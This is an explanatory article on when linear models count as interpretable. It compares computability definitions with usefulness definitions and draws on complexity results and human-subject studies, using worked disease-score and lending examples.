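# When is a linear model interpretable? Computing the output versus usefulness and justified trust

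## What does it mean to call a linear model interpretable in itself?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works and why it produces its outputs. Researchers call some kinds of model interpretable because of their form alone, and linear models are the usual first example. Deep neural networks, the technology behind chatbots, are among the hardest to interpret. An engineer can print out every number inside one and still not know why it gave a particular answer. The difference matters most in fields like medicine and lending, where someone is accountable for a decision that a model helped to make.

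There is no generally accepted definition of interpretability. In *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) tabulate differing definitions from thirteen publications. Several depend on whether a human can understand the model's operations. One, from Berente and colleagues, depends on the reader, so a model may be interpretable for one person and not for another. Two ideas of interpretability set different tests for a linear model. The first requires that people be able to work out the model's output. The second requires that the model help them understand its subject and judge when to rely on it.

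### Models, features and coefficients

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a trained model as a function that produces a prediction from an input, using parameters fixed by earlier measurements. Training, or fitting, sets those parameters. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity is also a model, with a single parameter, and a neural network differs from it mainly in size.

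The inputs to a model are its features: a patient's age, say, or a loan applicant's number of late payments. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. It usually adds a constant as well. For three features, the University of Edinburgh's course notes *Linear regression* write this as

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

where the w's are the coefficients and b is the constant. The standard training method, ordinary least squares, chooses the values that make the sum of the squared errors on past cases as small as possible. None of this is new. Legendre and Gauss worked with linear regression at the beginning of the 19th century, as Christoph Molnar recalls in the *Introduction* to the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*.

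Here is a small linear model for predicting a disease. It is made up, and no clinic uses it:

disease score = blood pressure − 100 − 0.5 × age

A higher score means the disease is more likely, according to the model. The two features are blood pressure, with a coefficient of 1, and age, with a coefficient of −0.5. The constant is −100. A 60-year-old with a blood pressure reading of 150 gets a score of 150 − 0.5 × 60 − 100 = 20. An 80-year-old with the same reading gets 150 − 0.5 × 80 − 100 = 10.

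Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that in such a model we know exactly what each feature contributes to a prediction, namely its coefficient times its value. For the 60-year-old, blood pressure contributes 150 and age contributes −30. These contributions and the constant add up to the score. The coefficients are the same for every patient, so one more point of blood pressure adds 1 to the score at any age, and one more year of age subtracts 0.5 at any blood pressure.

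Other kinds of model lack that last property. A decision tree is a series of questions, usually about one feature at a time, in which each answer determines the next question. A tree for the same invented disease might first check whether the reading is above 140. If not, it outputs "low". If so, it checks whether the patient is over 50 and outputs "medium" or "high" accordingly. Age therefore has no effect for patients with readings of 140 or below, and the output jumps at a threshold, whereas the linear model's output changes gradually. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) describes a real tree, START, which ambulance crews can memorise and use to sort emergency patients in seconds.

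An additive model stays closer to the linear one. It still adds up one term per feature, but each term can be a curve:

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Bau's example is a model that predicts income from the calendar year, a person's age and their education. Each feature has its own curve, and a reader gets a prediction by finding the height of each curve at the feature's value and adding the three heights. In the disease example, the term −0.5 × age would become a curve that might run flat until 40 and bend after that. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Neither kind of model lets age's contribution depend on blood pressure, but *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension of additive models that adds terms for pairs of features.

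A single unit in a neural network multiplies and adds, much like a small linear model. But the network passes the results through a non-linear step, feeds them into another layer, and repeats this many times. Molnar writes in the textbook's chapter *Methods Overview* that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications and that no human can follow the path from input to output.

In exchange, the network can fit patterns that a straight line misses. How much this helps depends on the data. The LMU Munich lecture slides *Inherently Interpretable Models* compare several models on records of bike rentals. A linear model accounted for 83% of the variation and a single decision tree for 74%. A random forest, which combines many trees, reached 88%, and a tuned boosting model, another combination of trees, reached 89%. The linear model therefore beat the single tree and was only about six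 points behind the best model. The gap would be larger with images or text, where a single pixel or word means little on its own.

### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

Molnar's textbook divides the field in two. One part is intrinsic interpretability, which the current edition calls interpretability by design, and it comes from restricting training to models of an understandable form. The simplest example given is linear regression. An earlier edition, in *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, counted such models as interpretable "due to their simple structure" and gave short decision trees and sparse linear models as examples. In a sparse linear model, only a few features have nonzero coefficients.

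The convention is widespread. The Munich slides list linear models first among the model classes "deemed interpretable". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which ran sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets, credits the linear family with the highest degree of transparency of any it tried. However, the study assumed this transparency and did not test it. Billa and colleagues measured accuracy, training time and how well the models performed on unfamiliar data, but not whether anybody understood the models. They explain that they used stand-ins, such as the sparsity of a linear model or the size of a tree, because interpretability depends on subjective human judgement.

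The other main approach is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a model after training. Permutation feature importance, for example, shuffles the values of one feature among the cases and records how much the model's error grows. If shuffling everyone's age barely increases the error, the model was not relying much on age. Another method, LIME, takes a single prediction of a complicated model and fits a simple model, typically a sparse linear one, that imitates the complicated model on similar cases. The convention that linear models are understandable is so well established that researchers often use them to explain opaque models.

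Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if a post-hoc explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a user often can't tell where. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten. A linear model avoids this problem because the formula people read is also the formula that produces the score.

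Gao and colleagues call interpretability intrinsic if the parts of a model that people can interpret are used to compute its output, so that changing them changes the output. The disease score meets this criterion, since replacing 0.5 with 0.4 raises the 60-year-old's score from 20 to 26. Editing a LIME explanation, by contrast, doesn't change the output of the model it explains. Gao and colleagues write that for decades the intrinsic approach was largely confined to simple models, such as linear and additive ones. Their survey covers recent attempts to build language models that meet the same criterion.

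The line between intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability is less clear than the definitions suggest, as Molnar acknowledges. Suppose that the average patient is 50 years old and has a reading of 130, which gives a score of 5. Compared with that patient, the 60-year-old gains 20 points from blood pressure and loses 5 from age, so the score is 5 + 20 − 5 = 20. These differences from the average are Shapley values, which textbooks normally list among the post-hoc methods, but here computing them takes only the model's coefficients and some subtraction. Logistic regression, a linear model whose total passes through an S-shaped curve to become a probability, is usually classed as intrinsically interpretable. But its coefficients don't directly give the change in the probability, so finding the effect of ten more years of age takes a further calculation.

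Calling a linear model interpretable in itself means that its formula is the explanation, so no second method is needed to explain it. This leaves open what a person should be able to learn from reading the formula.

### Two questions about one formula

A reader seeing the disease score for the first time can compute the model's output for any age and blood pressure. The calculation takes one halving and two subtractions, which most people can do in their heads.

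It is harder to say whether the reader now knows how age relates to the disease. They know that each year of age lowers the score by half a point, but whether they can learn anything about the disease from this, and if so what, depends on facts about patients that the arithmetic doesn't establish. Ease of computation depends on a model's form, not on whether its numbers are right. If we change the minus sign in front of the age term to a plus, for example, the 60-year-old's score becomes 150 − 100 + 30 = 80. The new formula is just as easy to compute, but it ranks older patients above younger ones with the same blood pressure, where the old one ranks them below. Gambhir and colleagues make the same observation about Newton's law, which is equally easy to grasp whether the gravitational constant has its measured value or is simply 1.

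Under the computational definition, a model is interpretable if a person can work out the output from the features and coefficients in reasonable time, stepping through every calculation (Lipton, 2016, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*). Nothing else about the model matters, including what it predicts and who uses it.

Under the usefulness definition, a model is interpretable only if it helps domain experts understand their domain and judge when to rely on the model. The definition comes mainly from Rudin, who says an interpretable model has a form that makes it useful to someone or that respects what experts know about the field. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) supply the part about reliance in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, where they stress that an interpretable model lets users decide whether to trust it, and that users may well decide not to.

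Gambhir and colleagues similarly distinguish being able to follow or approximate a model's workings from being able to connect the model with knowledge of its subject. But they call only the first "interpretability" and the second "explainability", while Rudin uses "explanation" for post-hoc accounts of black boxes. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the disease score and still disagree about whether it is interpretable, because they use the word differently.

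### What hangs on the choice for a hospital or a bank

This question arises in US law when a hospital buys software to advise its doctors. The Food and Drug Administration's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), sets out which advisory programs fall outside medical device regulation. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, the software must be meant to let a professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. Suppose the software is the disease score, with the formula on the screen. A doctor can redo the sum and confirm that 20 is correct. If reviewing the basis means checking the calculation, the computational definition identifies the right models. If it means judging whether 20 is a sensible score for the patient, the doctor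 also has to know whether subtracting 30 points for age makes medical sense, and the hospital should choose software by the usefulness definition.

Banks face a more modest demand. Under the official interpretation of US credit rules by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, a lender that turns down an application must disclose the principal reasons. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the interpretation as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an application", so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A linear model makes such a notice easy to write because the bank can compare the applicant's contributions with those of a typical borrower and name the features that lowered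 the score most. Lipton reports that FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores, cites interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression.

Being able to compute the model therefore gives the bank most of what it needs for the notice. The bank's risk managers need more than the notice contains. They have to decide whether to keep using the model for lending when house prices fall or a new kind of customer starts to apply, so they need to know whether length of residence is still related to repayment.

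## What must a user be able to compute?

The disease score passes the computational test easily, but it has only two features. The test is harder to apply to a larger model. People will disagree about how long a reasonable time is, and about whether someone has to understand the whole model or only complete one calculation. They may also want to compute things other than the output, such as what an applicant would have to change to get a different decision.

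### The whole model, its parts and its training

The computational definition comes from a longer account of transparency that covers the whole model, its separate parts and the procedure that trains it. Lipton republished this account almost unchanged in 2018.

The property for the model as a whole is simulatability, which in the strictest sense means that a person can contemplate the entire model at once. Lipton makes this concrete with the step-by-step test that the computational definition adopts. The disease score would also pass this test with its labels removed, because someone who knew only that x₁ is 150 and x₂ is 60 could still work out the answer, 20.

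Decomposability requires that every input, coefficient and calculation have an intuitive explanation. The unlabelled copy fails because nobody can say what x₂ is. The labelled version does better because blood pressure and age are familiar quantities, and we can read the coefficients as the strength of each one's association with the disease. The constant, −100, is harder to explain. Taken literally, it is the score when age and blood pressure are both zero, and no living patient has a blood pressure of zero.

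Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Fitting a linear model provably leads to a single best set of coefficients, provided that no feature is an exact combination of the others. Two analysts with the same data will therefore get the same model. Deep learning has no such guarantee, and two training runs on the same data usually produce different networks. Lipton remarks that humans have none of these forms of transparency.

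Researchers still use the three labels, but not always in the same sense. Billa and colleagues classify linear regression as decomposable and keep "simulatable" for decision trees and for short equations that a program finds by searching. This fits their set-up, since they limited the trees to a depth of six but put no limit on the number of features in a linear regression. They call a method algorithmically transparent if people can inspect how it gets from input to output, so the label describes prediction instead of training. It is hard to see what this definition would exclude, since anyone who has a neural network's weights can also inspect each multiplication.

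### The size of a model and the length of one calculation

A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path contains 1,048,575 questions in total. Only 20 of them apply to any one patient, so a nurse given those 20 could work through one case in a few minutes and still not know what answers the tree gives for other patients.

A linear model with 1,000 features is about a thousand times smaller. It consists of 1,000 coefficients and a constant, and someone could print it on a few sheets of paper. One prediction, however, uses all of it: 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions. At ten seconds a step, that takes about five and a half hours. (The work shrinks if most features are zero, as in a spam filter that adds up coefficients only for the words an email contains.)

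Which of the two models is easier to simulate depends on the measure. The linear model's calculation is 100 times as long as the tree's, but the tree is 1,000 times as large. Lipton noticed that trees can grow much faster than the paths through them and suggested that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the computation behind a prediction and one based on the size of the model. The phrase "step through every calculation" points to the first subtype, while "contemplate the entire model at once" points to the second, which neither model satisfies because both are too large.

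### Lipton's case against linear models

Lipton concludes that linear models, decision trees and rule systems are not intrinsically interpretable. How much time is "reasonable" is subjective, but human cognition is limited, so the defensible answers might span only several orders of magnitude. A linear model can have any number of features, so some linear models will fail even a generous standard. Being linear is therefore not enough to make a model interpretable.

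A sufficiently large linear model can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A linear model with 1,000 features has 1,001 parameters. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13, few enough that a patient person could compute its output with a pencil.

Lipton's other objection is that linear models often need hand-built features to compete with neural networks, and the coefficients of such features have no plain meaning. To predict an outcome from hourly blood pressure readings, for example, a neural network can use the readings nearly raw, while a linear model may need a feature such as the steepest fall in any six-hour window divided by the patient's usual variation. Lipton cites an earlier study of clinical records, written with David Kale and Randall Wetzel, in which linear models could approach the accuracy of recurrent neural networks only by giving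 up decomposability. Choosing between a linear and a deep model is therefore often a choice between algorithmic transparency and decomposability. Lipton also warns that even a familiar feature's coefficient can change sign depending on which other features are in the model.

Billa and colleagues report a similar drawback. They let some of their linear models use products and powers of the original features, which improved accuracy but greatly increased the number of terms. Twenty features, for example, yield 1,770 terms when all products up to the third degree are included, such as age × age × blood pressure.

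The obvious reply is that Lipton has only shown interpretability to be a matter of degree. A 1,000-feature model can be hard to interpret without the disease score being opaque. Lipton accepts that linear models differ in this way, noting that simulatability fits the common claim that sparse linear models are more interpretable than dense ones. On this view, "linear models are interpretable" is a careless way of saying that small linear models are, and it is unfair to compare a huge linear model with a tiny network.

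The reply is right, but it may establish less than its defenders hope. A linear model with 13 numbers has 12 features and takes 12 multiplications and 12 additions, while the 13-number network takes nine multiplications, nine additions and three checks for whether a number is negative. If computing the output is all that matters, the linear model has no advantage. It has one only when we want to know something else, such as how ten more years of age would change the output. In the linear model, the change is ten times the age coefficient for every patient, whereas in the network we have to redo the calculation, and the answer may differ between patients.

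### Three questions about a decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) tried to make this kind of difference exact in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. A computer can evaluate both linear models and neural networks quickly, so they asked how much computation it takes to answer questions about a decision. They call one class of models more interpretable than another on a particular question if that question belongs to a lower complexity class for the first than for the second.

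In their setting, every feature and every output is either yes or no. The linear models output yes if the weighted sum of the features reaches a cut-off. The neural networks can have any number of layers. The third class is decision diagrams, which work like decision trees except that separate branches can rejoin. No path through a diagram tests the same feature twice.

*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives a small example with five features, which becomes a lending rule if we invent labels for them. A steady job counts 5 points, owning a home 1, an earlier default −3, a long credit history 2 and a recent loan application −1. The bank approves anyone with at least 5 points. An applicant has a steady job, a long credit history and a recent loan application, but no home and no earlier default. The total is 5 + 2 − 1 = 6, so the bank approves.

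The smallest change is the fewest features we must flip to reverse the decision. Here that number is one, because the same applicant with a default on record would have 3 points and be refused. Barceló and colleagues imagine that a journal's software rejects a paper and the author learns that a better motivation and two fewer formulas would have been enough for acceptance.

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the other features are. We want the smallest one. The steady job alone is not enough, since an applicant with a job, a default and a recent application has only 1 point. An applicant with a job and no default could still have as few as 4 points. Adding the long credit history raises that minimum to 6, so the smallest sufficient reason has three features.

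Counting completions means fixing some features and counting how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes. If we fix that the applicant has a job and no default, three features remain open, giving eight combinations, and the bank approves seven of them. If the open features are independent and each is equally likely to be present or absent, such an applicant has a 7 in 8 chance of approval.

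Barceló and colleagues state their results using standard complexity classes. A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which usually makes it practical to solve. For NP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. For coNP-complete problems, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than both, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still. These comparisons assume that the classes differ, as most computer scientists believe.

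| Question | Linear models | Decision diagrams | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

Linear models do well on the first three questions because we can rank their features. In the lending example, the job supports the approval with 5 points, the absence of a default with 3 and the credit history with 2, while the other two features count against it. We find the smallest change by flipping features from the top of the list until the decision changes. We find the smallest sufficient reason by fixing features from the top until nothing below can change the decision. A decision diagram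 has no such list, since the importance of a feature depends on the answers to earlier questions in the diagram. In the worst case, finding its smallest sufficient reason means searching through an enormous number of sets of features.

Counting the combinations that lead to approval reverses the order, because it is easier in a diagram than in a linear model. In a diagram, a program starts from the final answers and works backwards, adding up the approvals below each question. In a linear model, each open feature doubles the number of combinations, so 30 open features give more than a billion. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting in a linear model is as hard as counting the ways to pack a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit.

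They also show that counting becomes manageable if the coefficients are small whole numbers. With 30 features and coefficients between −5 and 5, for example, the total can take at most 301 values. A program can go through the features one by one and tally how many combinations reach each value, which takes about 9,000 entries instead of a billion. For other linear models, efficient methods can approximate the count to any desired accuracy. Neither method works for neural networks in general.

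The diagrams' advantage in counting also comes partly from measuring work relative to the size of the model. A diagram with a million questions is allowed far more steps than a small one. A quick procedure for rewriting every linear model as a diagram would make counting quick for linear models too, so under the usual assumptions no such procedure exists.

### Explaining one decision or all of them

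These questions concern one applicant at a time. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied explanations that must hold for every applicant. A global sufficient reason is a set of features such that any two applicants who match on them get the same decision.

For linear models, finding the smallest such set for all applicants is coNP-complete, but finding it for a single applicant takes polynomial time. For decision diagrams, the global task takes polynomial time and the local one is NP-complete. For neural networks both are hard, but the global task is easier. Bassan and colleagues attribute the global task's advantage in these two cases to a theorem that every model has exactly one minimal global set, whereas a single decision can have exponentially many minimal reasons. Linear models don't get this benefit because their ranking depends on knowing the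 applicant.

A linear model applies the same coefficients to everybody, but because its decisions depend on a cut-off, a feature with a positive coefficient may never affect one. Suppose a bank requires 5 points and gives 5 for a steady job, 5 for savings and 1 for owning a home. Without the home, an applicant has 0, 5 or 10 points, so the extra point never changes the decision. We can see this by listing the totals for three features, but with 100 features and uneven coefficients, we would have to rule out every combination that falls just short of the cut-off. Deciding whether a feature is redundant in this sense is also coNP-complete. A lender might well need the answer, since Bassan and colleagues suggest that protected characteristics such as gender ought to be redundant.

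Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, extended the analysis to additive models, including linear ones. They found that Shapley values, which took only some subtraction for the disease score, become #P-hard to compute once a cut-off turns the score into a yes or no. Checking for redundancy in a linear model is easy if features can take any value on a continuous scale, as blood pressure roughly can, because a feature is then redundant only if its coefficient is zero. For the questions that involve counting, they recommend rounding the coefficients, at least where each feature has only a few possible values.

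Linear models lose most of their advantages when they are combined. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved that explaining a vote between just two linear models is intractable, while explaining a vote among a few decision trees remains manageable. Models that look simple can also be hard to explain. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reports a stark contrast between decision trees and decision lists, which seem simpler because they are if-then rules applied in order. It concludes that even models designed for interpretability can take exponential time to explain.

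The most recent results make it harder to define interpretability by complexity. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point out that strict global explanations often include nearly every feature and so are uninformative. In the lending rule, for example, each of the five features is decisive for somebody. They therefore relax the requirement, so that the chosen features only have to settle the decision with a certain probability, averaged over a dataset. For any model, including a deep neural network, a computer can then find a global explanation with no superfluous features in polynomial time. Finding the corresponding explanation of a single decision remains NP-hard. Efficient explanation is probably not all there is to interpretability, since deep networks would then be interpretable as a whole but not case by case. It is more plausible that people still don't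 understand these models, even though a computer can efficiently answer this one question about them. Barceló and colleagues had warned that their rankings depend on the choice of questions, and they did not claim to have found the right notion of interpretability.

### What worst-case complexity leaves out

An explanation can be quick to compute but too long for anyone to use. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features, one with a coefficient of 1,000 and the rest with a coefficient of 1. The model outputs yes when the total reaches 1,250. For an input with a yes on every feature, the smallest sufficient reason consists of the large feature and any 250 others. A program can find this list of 251 features almost instantly. If we fix only the large feature and choose the others by coin flips, the output is still yes with a probability above 0.999999.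 For a person, "because of the large feature" is therefore a much better explanation, although it is not strictly sufficient.

In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) fix the maximum length of an explanation before looking for the most accurate one. They cite psychological findings that people can process only about four or five interacting variables, a limit that complexity theory would not have supplied. In their invented example, a guaranteed explanation of a loan approval might need six conditions. An explanation with only two conditions, one on income and one on the ratio of debt to income, would be wrong for 2% of the applicants who meet both.

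The theory can also overstate how hard a problem is. It counts a problem as hard if it is hard for some models in the class, even if those models have unusual coefficients. Counting completions is #P-complete for linear models, but we did it for the lending rule in a few lines. The vote between two linear models is intractable in general, but with four features each, a person could tabulate every case by hand in an afternoon. Barceló and colleagues call this focus on the worst case a limitation, and suggest looking for the properties that determine how hard a model is to interpret in practice.

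The analysis does not account for decomposability. If we rename the lending rule's features x₁ to x₅, or replace them with products that mean nothing to a loan officer, every entry in the table stays the same.

Complexity analysis also largely leaves out size, which was Lipton's main concern. Complexity classes describe how the work grows as models get larger, so they apply to families of models rather than to individual models. The disease score and a linear model with 1,000 features belong to the same family, but the first takes a few seconds to work out by hand and the second takes most of a working day.

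## How large a model can people compute?

Those times hold only if people make no arithmetic mistakes. Several research groups have checked whether they do by giving people a model and an input and comparing their answers with the model's.

### Running a model from a worksheet

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online and asked each to run a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units. The models were trained on synthetic data and had two to five features named with letters, so background knowledge was no help. The tree looked like a flow chart. For the logistic regression, participants filled in a worksheet with a blank for each multiplication and for the total, and they could use a search engine to calculate the last step. For the network, they filled in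 the same worksheet once for each unit. The answer was always yes or no, so random guessing would be right half the time.

Next, participants saw the same model with one feature changed, for example from −85 to −89, and had to give the new answer. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks to fill in for the new ones. The change reversed the correct answer in half of the cases. The results below cover the 930 people who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried.

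| Model | Output correct | Effect of change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The logistic regression here amounts to a linear model with a cut-off, because its answer is yes exactly when the total is at least zero. It had at most five features and the worksheet set out every step, yet more than a third of the participants got the wrong answer. The share who made a mistake is probably higher, since some mistakes still lead to the right answer. If half of them do, only about 27% of participants worked through the logistic regression correctly, compared with 54% for the tree.

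Participants computed the logistic regression's output only slightly more reliably than the network's, and the difference could be due to chance. The difference was larger for the changed input, where participants did no better than guessing on the network. Both results are consistent with the earlier comparison between a linear model and a tiny network.

Slack and colleagues also wanted a measure of difficulty that works for any type of model, so they counted the operations a computer performs to process one input. In a tree, each question takes three operations: looking up the feature, checking whether the branch ends there, and making the comparison. Reading the final answer takes two more. A path with five questions therefore takes 17 operations, and one with ten takes 32.

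Participants took longer when a model required more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. The logistic regressions may have been too similar in size to show a trend, because the researchers had dropped a ten-feature dataset after seeing how long people took in the pilot.

Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, so Slack and colleagues suggested that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence for a limit. No tree or logistic regression in the study was that large, so the networks may have been hard for some other reason. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found more direct evidence that size matters for linear models. In their experiments on apartment prices, longer models were harder to simulate.

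### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Two models of the same length can differ in difficulty. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* using decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. Participants read rules about an alien's food preferences or its medical treatment. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody would have prior beliefs about the right answer, and used two topics to compare a harmless setting with one where mistakes could kill.

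In the simulation task, participants had to name a meal or drug that fitted the rules. In the verification task, they checked whether a suggested meal or drug fitted them. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether the verdict on the suggestion would change if, for example, the alien were anxious instead of hoarse.

New concepts slowed people down most. For example, a decision set might define "feverish" as "hot or shivering" and then use the word in its rules. Each additional concept added about six seconds to the time for a correct answer, compared with about one second for each additional rule. Going from the fewest concepts to the most added around 20 seconds, and lengthening the model added around 10. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating the same condition in several rules made little difference.

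Lage and colleagues found that people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept's definition each time than when they used a name for it. They had expected names to help by shortening the rules. Nobody has shown that this result carries over to linear models. If it does, it would count against the hand-built features that Lipton complained about, which a reader has to work out before multiplying them by their weights.

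None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. An earlier version, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also found large effects on time and much smaller ones on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people facing a harder model took longer instead of making more mistakes. They also selected for skill, keeping only 367 of 900 recruits in the analysis, mostly because the others failed the practice questions. Slack and colleagues kept nearly everybody, which may be why they found that accuracy fell as trees got larger.

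The type of question did affect accuracy. In the experiments on model size, the odds of a correct answer were only about a fifth to a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for simulation questions, and counterfactual questions took 14 to 21 seconds longer. People's accuracy at computing a model's output is therefore an overestimate of how well they can answer "what if" questions about the same model.

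### From a total to a probability

Slack's participants only had to answer yes or no. A loan officer may want the probability of default, which has to lie between 0 and 1, but the total in a logistic regression can be any number, such as 7 or −40.

Logistic regression gets around this by treating the total as log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. Odds can be any positive number, and their logarithm can be any number at all. The model is

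ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and solving for the probability gives p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), which is the S-shaped curve. Adding one unit to a feature adds its coefficient w to the log-odds. This multiplies the odds by e^w, but the effect on the probability depends on where it started.

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a coefficient of 1.61, roughly the natural logarithm of 5. If the feature is the number of late payments and the output is the risk of default, each late payment multiplies the odds of default by 5. For an applicant whose risk starts at 10%, the numbers are as follows.

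| Extra late payments | Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 | −0.59 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 2 | 1.02 | 2.78 | 74% |
| 3 | 2.63 | 13.89 | 93% |

Each late payment adds 1.61 to the log-odds, but the probability rises by 26 percentage points, then 38, then 20. For an applicant who starts at 25%, a single late payment raises the risk to 62.5%. If the bank classes everyone at 50% or above as high-risk, one late payment moves this second applicant into the high-risk group but not the first, a difference that people can't work out from the coefficient alone.

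Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the S-shaped curve with three straight lines: flat at 0 for low totals, flat at 1 for high totals, and a slope in between. The formula for the slope is

probability ≈ 0.5 + total / 5.2

They prove that no other curve made of three straight pieces has a smaller squared error. The bank can divide the old coefficients by 5.2 instead of retraining the model. The coefficient of 1.61 becomes 0.31, so each late payment adds 31 percentage points for any applicant on the slope. One more late payment takes the first applicant from 8% to 39% and the second from 29% to 60%. The slope crosses 50% at the same total as the S-shaped curve, so the bank's high-risk group stays the same.

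The loss of performance was small on public credit and bankruptcy data. The probability that a model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter, a standard measure, fell by at most about 0.003, and the average gap between predicted and actual default rates grew by roughly 0.005. The bigger drawback is that every predicted risk below 7% becomes 0 and every one above 93% becomes 1. On data from the lender Lending Club, this happened to about 80% of the predictions of some additive models. A bank that charges different interest rates for 1% and 5% risks could not use the result.

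Dervovic and colleagues tested whether linearised models are easier for people to use than logistic ones. They surveyed AI researchers and practitioners at their own employer, JPMorgan, and analysed the answers of 36. Each scenario showed a constant, two coefficients, an input and the resulting output. Participants had to say in which direction and by how much the output would move if one feature changed. With the linearised models, they judged the direction correctly more often, by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval), and the size of the change more often, by 23 to 50 points. When asked about size with the logistic models, participants most often answered "don't know".

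The researchers deliberately didn't tell participants what kind of model they were looking at. Participants had to guess the rule from three training examples, and "multiply and add" is much easier to guess than an exponential curve. This may help explain the poor result for logistic regression, even though the participants were specialists working with two features. The survey is good evidence that publishing a model's coefficients isn't enough, even for experts, but weaker evidence that the same people would fail if they had the formula and a calculator.

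### A formula for the difficulty of formulas

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to predict how hard a formula is to interpret from its form. They collected 2,672 answers from 334 people recruited through universities and social media. Some questions asked for an output, such as the value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is about −1, so the right choice among the four options was −41. Other questions asked about a formula's behaviour, such as whether its output stays within bounds as one variable changes.

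The researchers multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' average confidence and fitted a linear model to the result:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × length − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nestings

Length counts every variable, constant and operation. Non-arithmetic operations include cosines and square roots. A nesting is one non-arithmetic operation applied directly to the result of another.

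When we score linear models this way, each extra feature adds a variable, a coefficient, a multiplication and an addition, which lowers the score by 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8 points. A linear model with three features scores 73.5 and one with ten scores 60.9. A square root lowers the score by 4.1 points, more than two extra features do. This fits the finding that people had more trouble with the curve in logistic regression than with the sum that went into it.

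The formula is only a rough guide. It explained about half the variation in a dataset of 73 points, with an average error of 26%. The survey's formulas used only four variables, so the score for ten features is an extrapolation. At 44 features the score drops below zero, even though a person taking ten seconds a step could finish the sum in about 15 minutes.

### Predicting a model without computing it

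In several recent studies, people read charts instead of doing sums. In a study with 57 participants, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024, *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*) found that the number of peaks and troughs in an additive model's curve predicts how much mental effort people report. A linear model's curve is a straight line, so it has no peaks or troughs.

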